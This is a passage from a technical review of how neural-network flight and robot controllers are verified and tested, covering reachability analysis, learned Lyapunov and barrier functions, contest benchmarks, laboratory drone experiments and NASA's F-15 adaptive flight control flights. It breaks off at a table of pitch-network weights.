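The calculation starts from a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit. A verifier has to find limits on the network's output that hold for every point in the box. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, which copy a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. If a unit's input keeps the same sign throughout the box, the unit either always copies it or always outputs zero. The difficulty comes from units whose input can take either sign within the box.

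*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that bounds the output of each nonlinear unit between two straight lines. Suppose the network computes N(x) = -2 relu(x), where relu is the rectified linear unit and x lies between -1 and 1. Over that range, relu(x) is at most 0.5x + 0.5 and at least ax, for any a between 0 and 1. Multiplying by -2 swaps the upper and lower bounds, so N(x) lies between -x - 1 and -2ax. In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output, substituting lines layer by layer until the bounds depend only on the original inputs. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training.

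If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier cuts the box in two and tries again on each half, where the lines fit more closely. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of these smaller boxes at once. The verifier also searches for an input that breaks the requirement. A run can end with a proof, with a counterexample or, if time runs out, with no verdict. Ending with no verdict is common and is not evidence that the system is unsafe.

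### One step of the running example

The reachable set contains every state that the plant can get to from the given starting states and disturbances. Take the running example with network output -2x, a tilt between 0 and 1 and a time step of 0.1 seconds, and assume for now that the tilt changes at a constant rate during the step. The next tilt is

x + 0.1(x - 3x - 2x) = 0.6x,

so it lies between 0 and 0.6. Suppose a program bounds the three parts separately:

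| Part | Contribution to the next tilt | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | x + 0.1x | 0 | 1.1 |
| Baseline controller | -0.3x | -0.3 | 0 |
| Network | -0.2x | -0.2 | 0 |
| Sum | | -0.5 | 1.1 |

The sum is a valid bound because it contains the true range, but it allows for impossible situations. The tilt could reach 1.1 only if the plant were at 1 while both controllers read 0, and -0.5 only if the plant were at 0 while both controllers read 1. The baseline controller and the network read the same sensor, so their outputs are correlated with each other and with the plant's motion, and computing the bounds separately ignores this correlation.

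Each step starts from the overestimated range of the step before, so the width of the computed range grows by a factor of 1.6 at every step. After one second, the computed range is 110 wide, while the true range has shrunk to 0.006. An engineer who saw only the computed range would conclude that nothing could be guaranteed about the loop, even though it settles within a second.

Because the baseline controller and the plant are both known formulas, merging them gives tighter bounds. Together they contribute 0.8x, and adding the network's separate limits gives a range of -0.2 to 0.8. The range now keeps its width of 1 from step to step, but it still doesn't shrink, because the calculation treats the network as an outside disturbance even when the network damps the motion.

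Cutting the starting range into pieces also tightens the bounds. With ten pieces, even the crude method gives -0.05 to 0.65. But a drone model has about 12 states, and cutting the range of each into ten pieces would make a trillion boxes.

### How tools keep the correlation

A better method expresses every quantity in terms of a shared symbol. The tilt becomes x = 0.5 + 0.5s, where s can be anything from -1 to 1. The plant term is then 0.55 + 0.55s, the baseline term -0.15 - 0.15s and the network term -0.1 - 0.1s. Their sum is 0.3 + 0.3s, which ranges from 0 to 0.6, the exact answer. Zonotopes are sets described by linear formulas in such shared symbols, and polynomial zonotopes also allow products and powers of the symbols.

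The straight lines that bound a network serve the same purpose, because they keep x in the formula. For the network N(x) = -2 relu(x) and tilts between -1 and 1, the next tilt is 0.8x + 0.1N(x). Substituting the two lines for N(x) shows that the next tilt lies between 0.7x - 0.1 and (0.8 - 0.2a)x. The limits are -0.8 and 0.8 when a = 0, and -0.8 and 0.6, the exact range, when a = 1. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe can search for the best value of a.

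*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) compares two approaches algebraically. The first bounds the effects of the plant and the network separately. The second adds the plant's coefficient to the network's slope before taking bounds, so that a stabilising network can offset an unstable plant. *BernBRS* (2026) goes further and rewrites several steps of the loop as one large network, with extra neurons that copy the state from layer to layer for use in the plant's equations. The rewriting is exact if each plant step is a linear formula plus a constant.

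A real plant also keeps moving between samples, while a digital controller holds its command constant. Solving the running example with the command held at -5x for 0.1 seconds gives a next tilt of 0.579x, compared with 0.6x from the constant-rate approximation. The equations for most nonlinear plants can't be solved exactly, so tools use Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that contains everything the polynomial leaves out. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the controller's output at each sampling instant, then bounds the plant's motion while that command is held. It keeps both results in the same polynomial form.

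Designers can also make the network easier to analyse by rounding its inputs to a coarse grid. The network then issues one fixed command for each grid cell, so the verifier no longer has to bound its output over a range of inputs. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) cites evidence that coarse rounding often reduces performance only slightly. Its own method uses failed reachability checks to work out how the controller should change.

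### Learned Lyapunov and barrier functions

A reachable set covers only a limited time. The alternative is to find a function whose behaviour over one step is enough to prove a property of all later steps. For the loop that turns x into 0.6x, the Lyapunov function V = x² shrinks to 0.36 of its value at every step, so the tilt x tends to zero. For a nonlinear plant with a network in the loop, a suitable V is usually too hard to write down by hand, so researchers train a second network to act as V. A verifier then checks that V falls everywhere in a chosen region and that no step leaves the region.

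A barrier function B proves that a system starting in any permitted state never reaches an unsafe one. B must be at most zero at every permitted starting state and positive at every unsafe state. After one step from any safe state, its value must also be at most λ times its value before the step, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose the tilt x starts within 0.5 of level and a tilt of 1 or more is unsafe. Then B = x² - 0.5 meets these conditions with λ = 0.36, so the tilt never becomes unsafe. A barrier function does not show that the drone returns to level, because a drone that swayed forever just inside the limit could also satisfy the conditions.

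The same check can include a known limit on disturbances. If a gust changes dx/dt by at most 0.4, the next tilt differs from 0.6x by at most 0.04, so a tilt within 0.1 of level stays within 0.1. The proof for an adapting weight gave a larger ultimate bound, 0.66, for a disturbance of the same size, partly because it had to allow for a weight error of up to 2.

Training usually alternates with checking. The verifier searches for states where the condition fails, and these become new training data. Li and colleagues warn that the resulting networks may still be hard to verify, and recommend including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. This made verification five times faster on a planar quadrotor model.

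The design closest to a baseline controller with a corrective network is in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (Pauli and Barreau, 2026), which adds a learned nonlinear correction to a linear baseline and trains it together with a Lyapunov function. Near the target state, the correction shrinks with the square of the distance, so its slope at the target is zero. This rules out the fault of the network 0.5 tanh(5x), which destabilised the running example around level flight. The paper's theorem for larger motions has a condition that must be checked after training. In two examples with two states each, Pauli and Barreau searched numerically for violations of a related condition on the Lyapunov function and found none, but they say this is not a formal certificate.

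Computing time rises steeply with the number of states. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, verified systems with two states in about 4 seconds, where the older solver dReal needed between 2 minutes and 11 hours. Verifying a cart balancing a pole, which has four states, took 21 hours. For a planar quadrotor with six states, they proved in 58 hours that the state cannot leave a certain region, but did not prove that the quadrotor settles.

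For the full quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, more than a million simulated paths all converged. If the starting points were independent random samples, this is good evidence that fewer than about 3 in a million fail to converge. It does not prove that every path converges, and longer searches kept finding states where the learned Lyapunov function did not fall.

### The yearly contest

Reachable-set methods can handle larger systems because they only have to compute the vehicle's motion from a small group of starting states. The best public comparison is the yearly contest for neural network control held by the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table gives the computing time each of three tools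 needed for a proof, or "Undecided" where the tool reached no verdict.

| Benchmark | States | Hidden layers × neurons | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
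| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | undecided | no result listed | undecided |

The quadrotor result is the most relevant to flight. The proof covers starting positions within 0.4 metres of the origin and starting velocities of up to 0.4 metres per second along each axis, but only if the drone starts exactly level and without rotating. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume.

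The difficulty depends on more than the number of states. The cart-pole benchmark has only four states, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times, compared with 50 for the quadrotor, and every step can widen the bounds. Only CORA verified it, and only after reducing each side of the starting box to 40 per cent of its original length, which leaves under 3 per cent of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its requirement, a speed limit that depends on distance. However, CORA's developers report that the computed set grew uncontrollably while simulations looked stable, so the requirement may not be the only cause.

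The way a network is trained makes a large difference to how long it takes to verify. The two navigation networks are the same size, but CORA verified the one trained on sets of states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single points. A team that wants a proof should plan for it before training the network.

The tools are also good at finding faults. A single simulated path that breaks the requirement is enough to prove a fault, provided that the tool bounds its numerical error. All three tools in the table found such a path for a 12-state aeroplane model within 7 seconds.

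Every network in the contest has at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Each controls the plant alone, whereas a corrective network shares control with a baseline controller. This difference should not be an obstacle, since the baseline's fixed formula can be included in the plant's equations. The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the list of problems the tools could decide hardly changed. The clearest progress was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

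### When the weights change

All these results apply to one set of weights. Once online adaptation changes a weight, the network that the software verified no longer exists.

One answer is to verify the system for every weight that the update law may reach. If the running example's network outputs wx and projection keeps w between -1 and 1, the next tilt lies between 0.7x and 0.9x, so the tilt shrinks at every step however w changes within those limits. Capping the network's output gives a similar guarantee without limiting the weights. If the correction can never exceed 0.5, a tilt within 0.25 of level stays there.

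This method fails where the network is most needed. For the damaged plant of the earlier examples, dx/dt = 3.5x + u, the next tilt is (1.05 + 0.1w)x. The network starts at w = 0, where the tilt grows by 5% at each step. A proof can cover a set of permitted weights that includes zero only if it uses the fact that the update law will move the weight in the right direction.

To compute bounds while the network adapts, software can treat the update law as part of the plant and each weight as an extra state. The running example would then have three states: the tilt, the reference model and the weight. Joshi and Chowdhary's simulated network would add more than 20,000 states, whereas the largest contest benchmarks have 12 in total. The method is therefore plausible only for designs that adapt a handful of weights, such as those in a small last layer.

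The system can also be verified again after each change. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for new obstacles. Its method draws a box around the obstacle and repairs the barrier function only inside it. If that fails, the method adjusts the controller there as well, and as a last resort it retrains locally. Further conditions at the edge of the box ensure that the old and new barrier functions fit together. The method succeeded in every test, on four benchmarks with five new obstacles, and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases and took 17.3 times as long where it worked. The repaired controllers earned 16.2 per cent less reward on average.

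Re-verification that takes tens of seconds is acceptable for an inspection robot that can wait, but a flight controller that adapts 100 times a second would make 2,000 changes during a 20-second repair. Re-verification therefore suits occasional batch updates, with the old network in control until the new one passes the check.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) uses a faster but weaker check for a plant model that the system relearns during operation. The check sets its safety margin from the model's recent prediction errors, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. When a new model replaces the old one, the program discards the old errors and starts collecting new ones. The margin is therefore based on the fewest samples just after a change, when the least is known about the new model.

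The remaining option is to check the certificate while the system runs, and only near the current state. This takes less computation, as Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) explain in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. A grid with 100 points along each of 12 dimensions has 10²⁴ points, but a path through the same space needs only about 100. At each observation, their monitor computes the region the system could reach in the near future and verifies the certificate there. If observations come every 0.05 seconds and a safe stop takes 0.5 seconds, the monitor has to cover the next 0.6 seconds and finish each check within 0.05 seconds.

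The monitor needs no access to the controller, so it stays valid when the network's weights change. But it needs a region that is certain to contain the future state. From a tilt of 0.5, with commands limited to 2 in either direction, the running example's tilt can reach anything from 0.34 to 0.76 in 0.1 seconds, and from -0.73 to 2.56 in 0.6 seconds. A monitor without information about the network has to allow for the worst command, so it may raise many false alarms if a safe stop takes a long time.

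### How far the bound depends on the plant model

The computed range of 0 to 0.6 assumes that the plant's coefficient is 1. If it is really 1.8, as in the earlier example of a modelling error, a tilt of 1 leads to 0.68 after one step. The loop is still stable, but the bound is false. If the actuator has lost 90 per cent of its effectiveness, the next tilt is 1.05x and the loop is unstable. A delay of three steps, or 0.3 seconds, between sensor and actuator also makes it unstable. The verifier would have reported a proof in every case, because it has no access to the real plant.

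In the contest, the verdict on a single pendulum depended on how the tool modelled the controller. The controller holds each command for 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified the system. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that acts continuously, and under that assumption it found a path that misses the target. In the running example, a controller that acts continuously gives 0.67x after 0.1 seconds, which is also outside the range computed for the step.

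The result can also depend on assumptions about people. One benchmark models a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools simplified this to a fixed choice. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the system safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and both found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst.

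Many benchmark plants are also much simpler than real vehicles. The aeroplane has a mass of 1, gravity of 1 and equal moments of inertia, and its aerodynamic forces form part of the control input. The quadrotor's equations contain no wind or motor lag. Only the unicycle has an explicit disturbance term, which is at most 0.0001. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing software, but a proof about such a model is not evidence about a particular aircraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists the fidelity of such abstractions as an open problem.

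Engineers can reduce the dependence by giving the verifier ranges instead of single values. If the running example's coefficient may be anything from 0.5 to 2, the next tilt lies between 0.55x and 0.70x, and the loop is provably stable for every plant in that range. Each uncertain value makes the computed sets wider and the verification slower, so the verifier may be unable to reach a result if a range is broad enough to cover severe damage. Engineers can test the ranges against flight records. If a measured state falls outside the set computed for it by more than the sensor's error, the model is wrong. However many measured states fall inside their sets, they don't show what happens in conditions that nobody has flown.

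## Experiments with deep networks on drones and robots

A computed bound is reliable only if the plant model is accurate, so researchers have to test the network on a real vehicle. For deep corrective networks, they have usually used a small drone in a laboratory, where a crash costs little and cameras track the drone's position.

### Landing with a capped slope

Near the ground, a drone's own downwash forms a cushion of air that adds lift. To train *Neural Lander*, Shi and colleagues recorded 250 seconds of manoeuvres at heights from 0.05 to 1.5 metres, then 100 seconds of random movement. They calculated the force that their ordinary model of the drone left unexplained, and trained a network of rectified linear units to predict it from the drone's state and motor commands. In flight, the controller subtracts the predicted force from the force it would otherwise command from the rotors.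 The prediction depends on motor commands that have not yet been computed, so the controller uses those from the previous cycle.

Compared with a fixed nonlinear controller, the network cut the height error on landing from 0.13 metres to zero and the sideways drift by up to 90 per cent. On a flight across a table, it cut the height error from 0.153 to 0.027 metres. These results show that the network helps, but not that a network is necessary. Shi and colleagues argue that integral and adaptive controllers respond too slowly near the ground, but this comparison doesn't test that claim, because the fixed controller is neither integral nor adaptive.

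The method that caps the network's slope, by limiting the product of the layers' largest stretching factors, is spectral normalisation. A layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W, and its largest stretching factor is the matrix's largest singular value, σ(W). Rectified linear units add no stretching of their own. If the network has n matrices and the designer wants a slope of at most γ, training replaces each matrix by

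W × γ^(1/n) / σ(W).

With three matrices and γ = 8, each can stretch a difference by at most 2.

The product of the layers' largest factors can greatly overestimate the network's true slope. Suppose the first of two layers multiplies one signal by 3 and another by 0.5, and the second layer multiplies the first signal by 0.5 and the other by 3. Both signals end up multiplied by 1.5, but the product of the largest factors is 9. Normalising this network for γ = 2 would reduce its slope to only 1/3. Training can adjust the weights to bring the slope closer to 2, but this isn't guaranteed.

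The designer also has to balance two effects when choosing γ. In the theorem for *Neural Lander*, the final tracking error is proportional to ε/(K - γρ), where ε is the largest prediction error, K the feedback gain and ρ a factor for how fast the commands change. A lower γ reduces the tracking error by making the denominator larger. But a network with too small a slope can't reproduce a force that changes sharply with height, so ε grows.

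### Features that hold in any wind

The same Caltech group later made the comparison with adaptive controllers, in *Neural-Fly*. Its central idea can be seen in a simple drag formula. If a drone moves at speed v in a wind of speed W, the drag is roughly proportional to

(v - W)² = v² - 2Wv + W².

The functions v², v and 1 are the same in every wind, and only their coefficients (1, -2W and W²) change. Real rotor aerodynamics has no formula this simple, so O'Connell and colleagues trained a deep network to supply the functions.

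The drone flew a two-minute random path in each of six winds. During training, each wind has its own coefficients, but all six share the same inner layers. Because a drone leans into the wind, its tilt indicates the wind speed, and the network could fit the data by memorising one force for each tilt. To prevent this, a second network is trained to predict the wind from the learned functions, and the first network is penalised when the prediction is correct. Spectral normalisation caps the slope of the first network here too.

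The controller updates the coefficients in flight using both the tracking error, as in the update law derived earlier, and the difference between the measured and predicted aerodynamic force. A regularising term limits the growth of the coefficients, much as leakage does.

In a wind tunnel at wind speeds up to 12.1 metres per second, the average tracking error was 66 per cent lower than with a fixed nonlinear controller. It was also lower than with two controllers that contain no neural network, by 42 per cent for an L1 adaptive controller and by 35 per cent for incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion, which estimates the disturbance force from measurements and cancels it.

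This is the most informative comparison among the drone experiments because O'Connell and colleagues also flew their own adaptation law with constants in place of the learned functions. That version performed about as well as the two other adaptive controllers, so the full method's advantage over them probably comes from the learned functions and not from a better update law or more careful tuning.

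O'Connell and colleagues attribute the difference to lag. A controller that estimates the force directly has to filter out noise, and the filter delays the estimate. For example, if a force swings back and forth once every two seconds and the filter has a time constant of 0.1 seconds, about 30 per cent of the force remains uncorrected. Suitable functions reproduce the same swing from the drone's changing speed and attitude, so the coefficients can stay almost constant and the lag matters much less.

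The 35 per cent figure applies to standard hardware. Other researchers had reached an error of 6.6 centimetres with incremental inversion, but they updated the controller 500 times a second and measured motor speeds with optical sensors. A drone with this setup has less lag for a network to remove.

*Neural-Fly* was also tested further outside its training conditions than most of this work. The drone flew in winds absent from the training data, outdoors with only onboard sensors, and through gates slightly wider than itself. A network trained on a different drone lost little accuracy. But all of these tests concerned wind and aerodynamics, and none involved a damaged drone.

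### A rotor that breaks in flight

Joshi and colleagues tested how their deep adaptive controller handles damage to a Parrot Mambo, a small commercial quadrotor with little computing power. The drone updates the network's last layer 200 times a second. A separate computer receives the flight data by radio, retrains the inner layers in batches and sends back new weights whenever they are ready.

The inner layers need examples of the true modelling error, which nobody can measure directly. Joshi and colleagues use the last layer's own estimates as the training examples. This is reasonable while those estimates are good, but accurate tracking alone doesn't ensure that. In the stability example, the tilt settled perfectly with a weight of -0.3 when the correct weight was -0.8. Inner layers trained on such estimates would learn the wrong value.

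For the fault test, the team chipped a rotor blade, commanded the drone to hover at one metre and waited for the blade to break. They compared a PID controller, an adaptive controller with a shallow network and a controller with the deep network. A PID controller is the standard fixed type, which responds to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

| Controller | Flights | Kept control |
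|---|---|---|
| PID | 2 | 0 |
| Adaptive, shallow network | 8 | 4 |
| Adaptive, deep network | 8 | 8 |

This is strong evidence that the fault was severe, but weaker evidence for the deep network. If the two adaptive controllers were equally good, all four failures would fall on the shallow one about 4 per cent of the time. At the 95 per cent confidence level, eight successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31 per cent. The team couldn't control how each blade broke, so the eight faults were not identical.

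The two PID crashes are even weaker evidence of a failure rate, since a controller that crashes in only 22 per cent of flights would crash twice in a row about one time in 20. Joshi and colleagues nonetheless conclude that PID cannot handle the fault even with extensive tuning. The test did not include an adaptive controller without a network.

In another experiment, they hung a cloth under the drone and flew it in strong wind, and the flapping cloth produced erratic forces. PID failed early, both adaptive controllers stayed stable, and the deep one tracked better. They ran the experiment three times to check that it was repeatable but published only the best run for each controller, which is weak evidence of how each performs at its worst.

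The deep controller also flew a figure of eight in high wind, starting with weights from a flight of the same figure without wind. It tracked better than with random starting weights. Starting with weights learned in simulation helped too. So the starting weights matter in practice, as they did in the 10,000 simulated starts of Patil and colleagues.

### A small network with no training data

Training in advance may not be necessary. Lamb, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Nonlinear Adaptive Control for Unmanned Aerial Systems Operating under Dynamic Uncertainties*, started with random weights and let the network learn entirely in flight. The network is tiny, with two inputs (roll and pitch), inner layers of 3, 4 and 8 units, and two outputs, for a total of 81 adjustable numbers. The last layer adapts continuously, and the inner layers retrain after every 100 samples. The network adds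 its output to the torque commands of an ordinary PID attitude controller, which remains in place so that an operator can disconnect the network if it malfunctions.

Lamb and colleagues hung a partly filled water bottle off-centre under a quadrotor and flew it in a circle of one metre radius in front of a fan blowing at 8 metres per second. They then flew it along a larger, four-petalled path, with walls around two of the petals to stir up the air. The table gives the average errors.

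| Controller | Circle, attitude | Circle, position | Petals, attitude | Petals, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID alone | 6.88° | 30.0 cm | not reported | not reported |
| PID + conventional adaptive controller | 6.13° | 26.7 cm | not reported | not reported |
| PID + Joshi and Chowdhary's deep controller | 4.93° | 24.4 cm | 8.31° | 70.0 cm |
| PID + Lamb and colleagues' controller | 3.06° | 16.6 cm | 2.10° | 47.0 cm |

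The attitude error on the circle is half that of the conventional adaptive controller. This comparison is less convincing than the one for *Neural-Fly*, because Lamb and colleagues took the settings of the two comparison controllers largely from an earlier paper by Joshi's group. Those settings may not have been the best for a different drone carrying a water bottle.

Besides the network, the new controller has an extra feedback term proportional to the attitude error and a small switching term, both of which would act even if the network's output were zero. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the higher feedback gain rather than the network. A flight with the network disconnected and these terms left on would have separated the two effects.

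On the second path, the older deep controller had an attitude error of 8.31 degrees. Lamb and colleagues didn't test PID on this path because the deep controller had already done better than PID on the circle. But the ranking of controllers can change with the path, and the error is large enough that the deep network may have made the drone fly worse than it would have with PID alone.

Anyone reusing the design should check two details of the mathematics. The paper defines the error as desired minus actual attitude, and with that sign the printed feedback term would push the drone away from its target. The drone flew well, so the software presumably used the opposite sign. The equations also treat torque as setting the roll rate directly, whereas torque changes the roll rate gradually. They therefore omit a stage of lag, so the stability theorem doesn't cover the drone as flown. Rohrs's counterexample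 depends on this kind of omission.

### Correcting the reference instead

The University of Toronto group left its drone's feedback loop unchanged and used a network to adjust the reference. *Deep neural networks as add-on modules for enhancing robot performance* (Zhou, Helwa and Schoellig, 2020) reports the fullest tests of this approach. The network has four hidden layers of 128 units and runs 7 times a second, a tenth of the rate of the position controller it assists. The group trained it on 400 seconds of smooth, wave-like flight, then had the drone follow 30 paths that visitors had drawn by hand on a mobile device.

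The earlier version of the network, with 36 inputs chosen by trial and error, reduced the average error by 49 per cent. The theory of inverse models led to a version with only 12 inputs, which reduced the average error by 54 per cent. Adding 30 other hand-drawn paths to the training data raised the reduction to 62 per cent. The remaining error was 0.07 to 0.15 metres, comparable to the drone's random wandering at hover, so a better network could have removed little more.

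The group also flew one path at seven speeds from 0.2 to 0.8 metres per second. The baseline controller's error rose quickly with speed, while the error with the network stayed nearly constant. The network reduced the average error across the seven speeds from 0.35 to 0.14 metres.

These tests used new paths but the same drone and laboratory. They included more test flights than the other drone experiments, but compared the network only with the baseline controller. Because the network receives the desired position four steps (0.57 seconds) ahead and the baseline does not, it is hard to judge from this comparison how much of the gain requires a deep network.

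In the running example, if the desired tilt is sin t and the baseline receives this as its reference, the tilt is off by up to 0.45. With such a preview, the reference becomes sin t + 0.5 cos t, and the error disappears once the initial transient has died away. This correction is a fixed linear formula, so a linear inverse fitted to the same 400 seconds of flight would have been a fairer comparison for the network.

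Zhou and colleagues also published cases in which the network made tracking worse, using simulated plants with unstable inverses. In their 2017 test, the network learned the inverse accurately, with an error of 0.059 in references that ranged over several units, but the tracking error rose from 4.2 to 27. In their 2020 test, the tracking error rose from 2.0 to 4.6. A network with a small training error can therefore still make tracking worse if the function it learns is the wrong one to put in the loop.

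A milder failure came from a common shortcut, which is to have the network work with positions relative to the drone instead of absolute ones. This reduced the data it needed about fifteenfold, but it assumes that the baseline controller eventually reaches any constant reference. When the group altered the baseline so that the drone climbed to only half the commanded height, the network could no longer remove the whole error. A simple step test could detect that problem beforehand. There is no such test for whether the training data are sufficient, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they could find out only by flying.

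### Residual reinforcement learning

All the networks described so far learn from a measured error, either in predicting a force or in tracking. In reinforcement learning, a network tries different actions and receives a score, the reward, for the result. Training from scratch can take millions of attempts, many of them involving violent movements. Residual reinforcement learning starts with a controller that already works reasonably well and trains a network to add corrections to the controller's commands.

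Two groups independently proposed this in 2018. Silver, Allen and colleagues, in *Residual Policy Learning*, tested it on six simulated manipulation tasks with faults such as sensor noise and miscalibrated controllers. They set the network's last layer to zero at the start, so the robot began by behaving exactly as it did under its existing controller. The first updates could still make it worse, because the part of the software that estimates future reward was untrained, so they trained that part alone for a while before letting the corrections change. Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, trained a real arm to fit a block between two others that could easily topple. The hand-built controller moved the arm towards its goal, and the network learned to deal with the contacts.

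The running example shows how trial and error can find a correction. The plant is dx/dt = 1.8x + u, the baseline is u = -3x, and the network adds wx to the baseline. Each attempt starts from a tilt of 1 and is scored by the integral of x², which equals 1/(2.4 - 2w). Lower scores are better. The score is 0.42 with w = 0, 0.45 with w = 0.1 and 0.38 with w = -0.1, so the learner moves w downwards without needing a model of the plant.

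Unlike the earlier update law, which stops when the plant matches its reference model, this learner keeps raising the effective gain because the training loss keeps falling however far w moves. If the training simulator has no sensor delay, the real machine may then oscillate. Designers counter this by penalising large or abrupt commands and by varying the simulator's delays, masses and friction during training.

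Recent work mostly puts the residual network on top of another learned controller. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to imitate human demonstrations, froze it, and then learned small corrections on a real humanoid with dexterous hands, using task success as the only reward. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used residual networks to collect successful attempts and then retrained the original model on those attempts. It reported 99 per cent success on LIBERO, a simulated set of manipulation tasks, and 100 per cent on its tasks with real arms.

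*ASAP* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which taught a Unitree G1 humanoid to perform athletic movements such as jumps, uses a residual network to correct the simulator rather than the controller. The network changes the commands inside the simulation so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did. The main controller then trains further in this corrected simulation and runs on the real robot without the residual network. Collecting the real data overheated motors and damaged two robots, so the team learned corrections for the ankle joints only.

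These results are weaker evidence for assurance than the success rates suggest. They measure whether a robot completes a task, and an arm that drops an object can usually try again, whereas a drone that lost stability at the same rate would crash within a day. The baseline is also often a large network, so disconnecting the correction does not leave a simple controller that engineers can analyse.

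### Rare failures

Short experiments can reveal frequent failures. *Neural Barriers* compared filters meant to keep a 38-gram drone away from obstacles in strong wind. Each filter had five flights of 150 seconds, or 12.5 minutes in total. The versions with a network broke the distance limit between 0.4 and 1.4 per cent of the time, while adaptive versions without one broke it 53 per cent of the time. A fixed filter that assumed the worst case broke it only 0.06 per cent of the time, but kept the drone farther from the obstacles.

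Showing that failures are rare takes far more flight time. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, then T hours without one show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/T per hour. Ten minutes of flight without a failure therefore show only that the rate is below about 18 failures an hour. Showing that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours without a failure, or almost three and a half years of continuous flight.

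Even that calculation is optimistic for an adaptive controller, because the failure rate may change over time. In the earlier example of a drifting weight, tracking improved steadily until the loop became unstable after about 2 minutes 20 seconds. The plots that Lamb and colleagues published cover 40 seconds. In that example, a hundred 40-second flights, each starting with fresh weights, would all have ended before the loop became unstable.

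Failures can be found by flying longer or by deliberately making them more likely. With a broken rotor, the shallow network had four failures in eight flights, a difference that hours of ordinary hovering might not have shown. Tests could also add sensor delay, weaken the motors or prolong level flight, and record how severe each condition must be before the drone loses control. This would measure the margin for that drone, which is more useful to an engineer than a count of uneventful flights.

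## Piloted flight tests on NASA's F-15 and later aircraft

The laboratory drones followed paths set by a computer. On a piloted aircraft, the pilot adds another feedback loop by watching how the aircraft responds and moving the stick to correct it. A corrective network changes that response, so it can also change what the pilot does. NASA tested pilots and corrective networks together in its Intelligent Flight Control System programme, which ran from 1999 to 2009. In the later flights, two test pilots flew set tasks with simulated failures, first without a corrective network and then with one.

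The aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B fighter with no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces. It had canards, small movable wings ahead of the main wings. The aircraft would have been unstable with the canards fixed, so its computers moved them according to the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings.

### The first phase

At first, a neural network with fixed weights supplied the controller's model of the aircraft. It worked as a compact lookup table of coefficients, such as how strongly the tail pitches the nose at a given speed. An optimal controller used these coefficients to recalculate its gains during flight. This version flew in 1999 and again in 2002 (Williams-Hayes, 2004, *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*).

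Pitch handling was poor in the 1999 flights. Engineers discovered only afterwards that they had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, while the aircraft had round ones. When the programme resumed in 2001, they left the error in place to test a second network, which would learn corrections in flight.

The second network flew in the summer of 2003. During a 15-second manoeuvre, the computer moved the control surfaces at different frequencies while a program estimated the coefficients from the aircraft's motion. The coefficient linking angle of attack to pitching moment was wrong by more than 50 per cent. The team had cut the number of estimated coefficients from 26 to 13 because a pilot's inputs move several surfaces together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

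The learned corrections went to a recorder and to the control room, but not to the controller. NASA (2003) announced the flights as a milestone towards landing badly damaged aircraft. The tests showed that the network could learn in flight, but not how the aircraft would behave with the network in the loop. Williams-Hayes therefore fed the corrections into a simulation, where the predicted pilot rating improved by more than two points on a ten-point scale. This is weak evidence, because a prediction of the same kind later gave 8.4 for a failure that pilots rated between 3 and 6.

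### The controller that learned in flight

In 2006 NASA connected learning neural networks to the F-15's flight controls. The baseline was a dynamic inversion controller with reference models for pitch and roll, plus conventional feedback on the tracking error. Three networks corrected it, one each for roll (six inputs), pitch (seven) and yaw (ten). Bosworth and Williams-Hayes label the pitch weights in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*.

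| Weight | Input to the pitch network |
|---|---|
| WQ1 | The baseline's pitch command |
| WQ2 | Pitch-rate error |
| WQ3 | Accumulated pitch-rate error |
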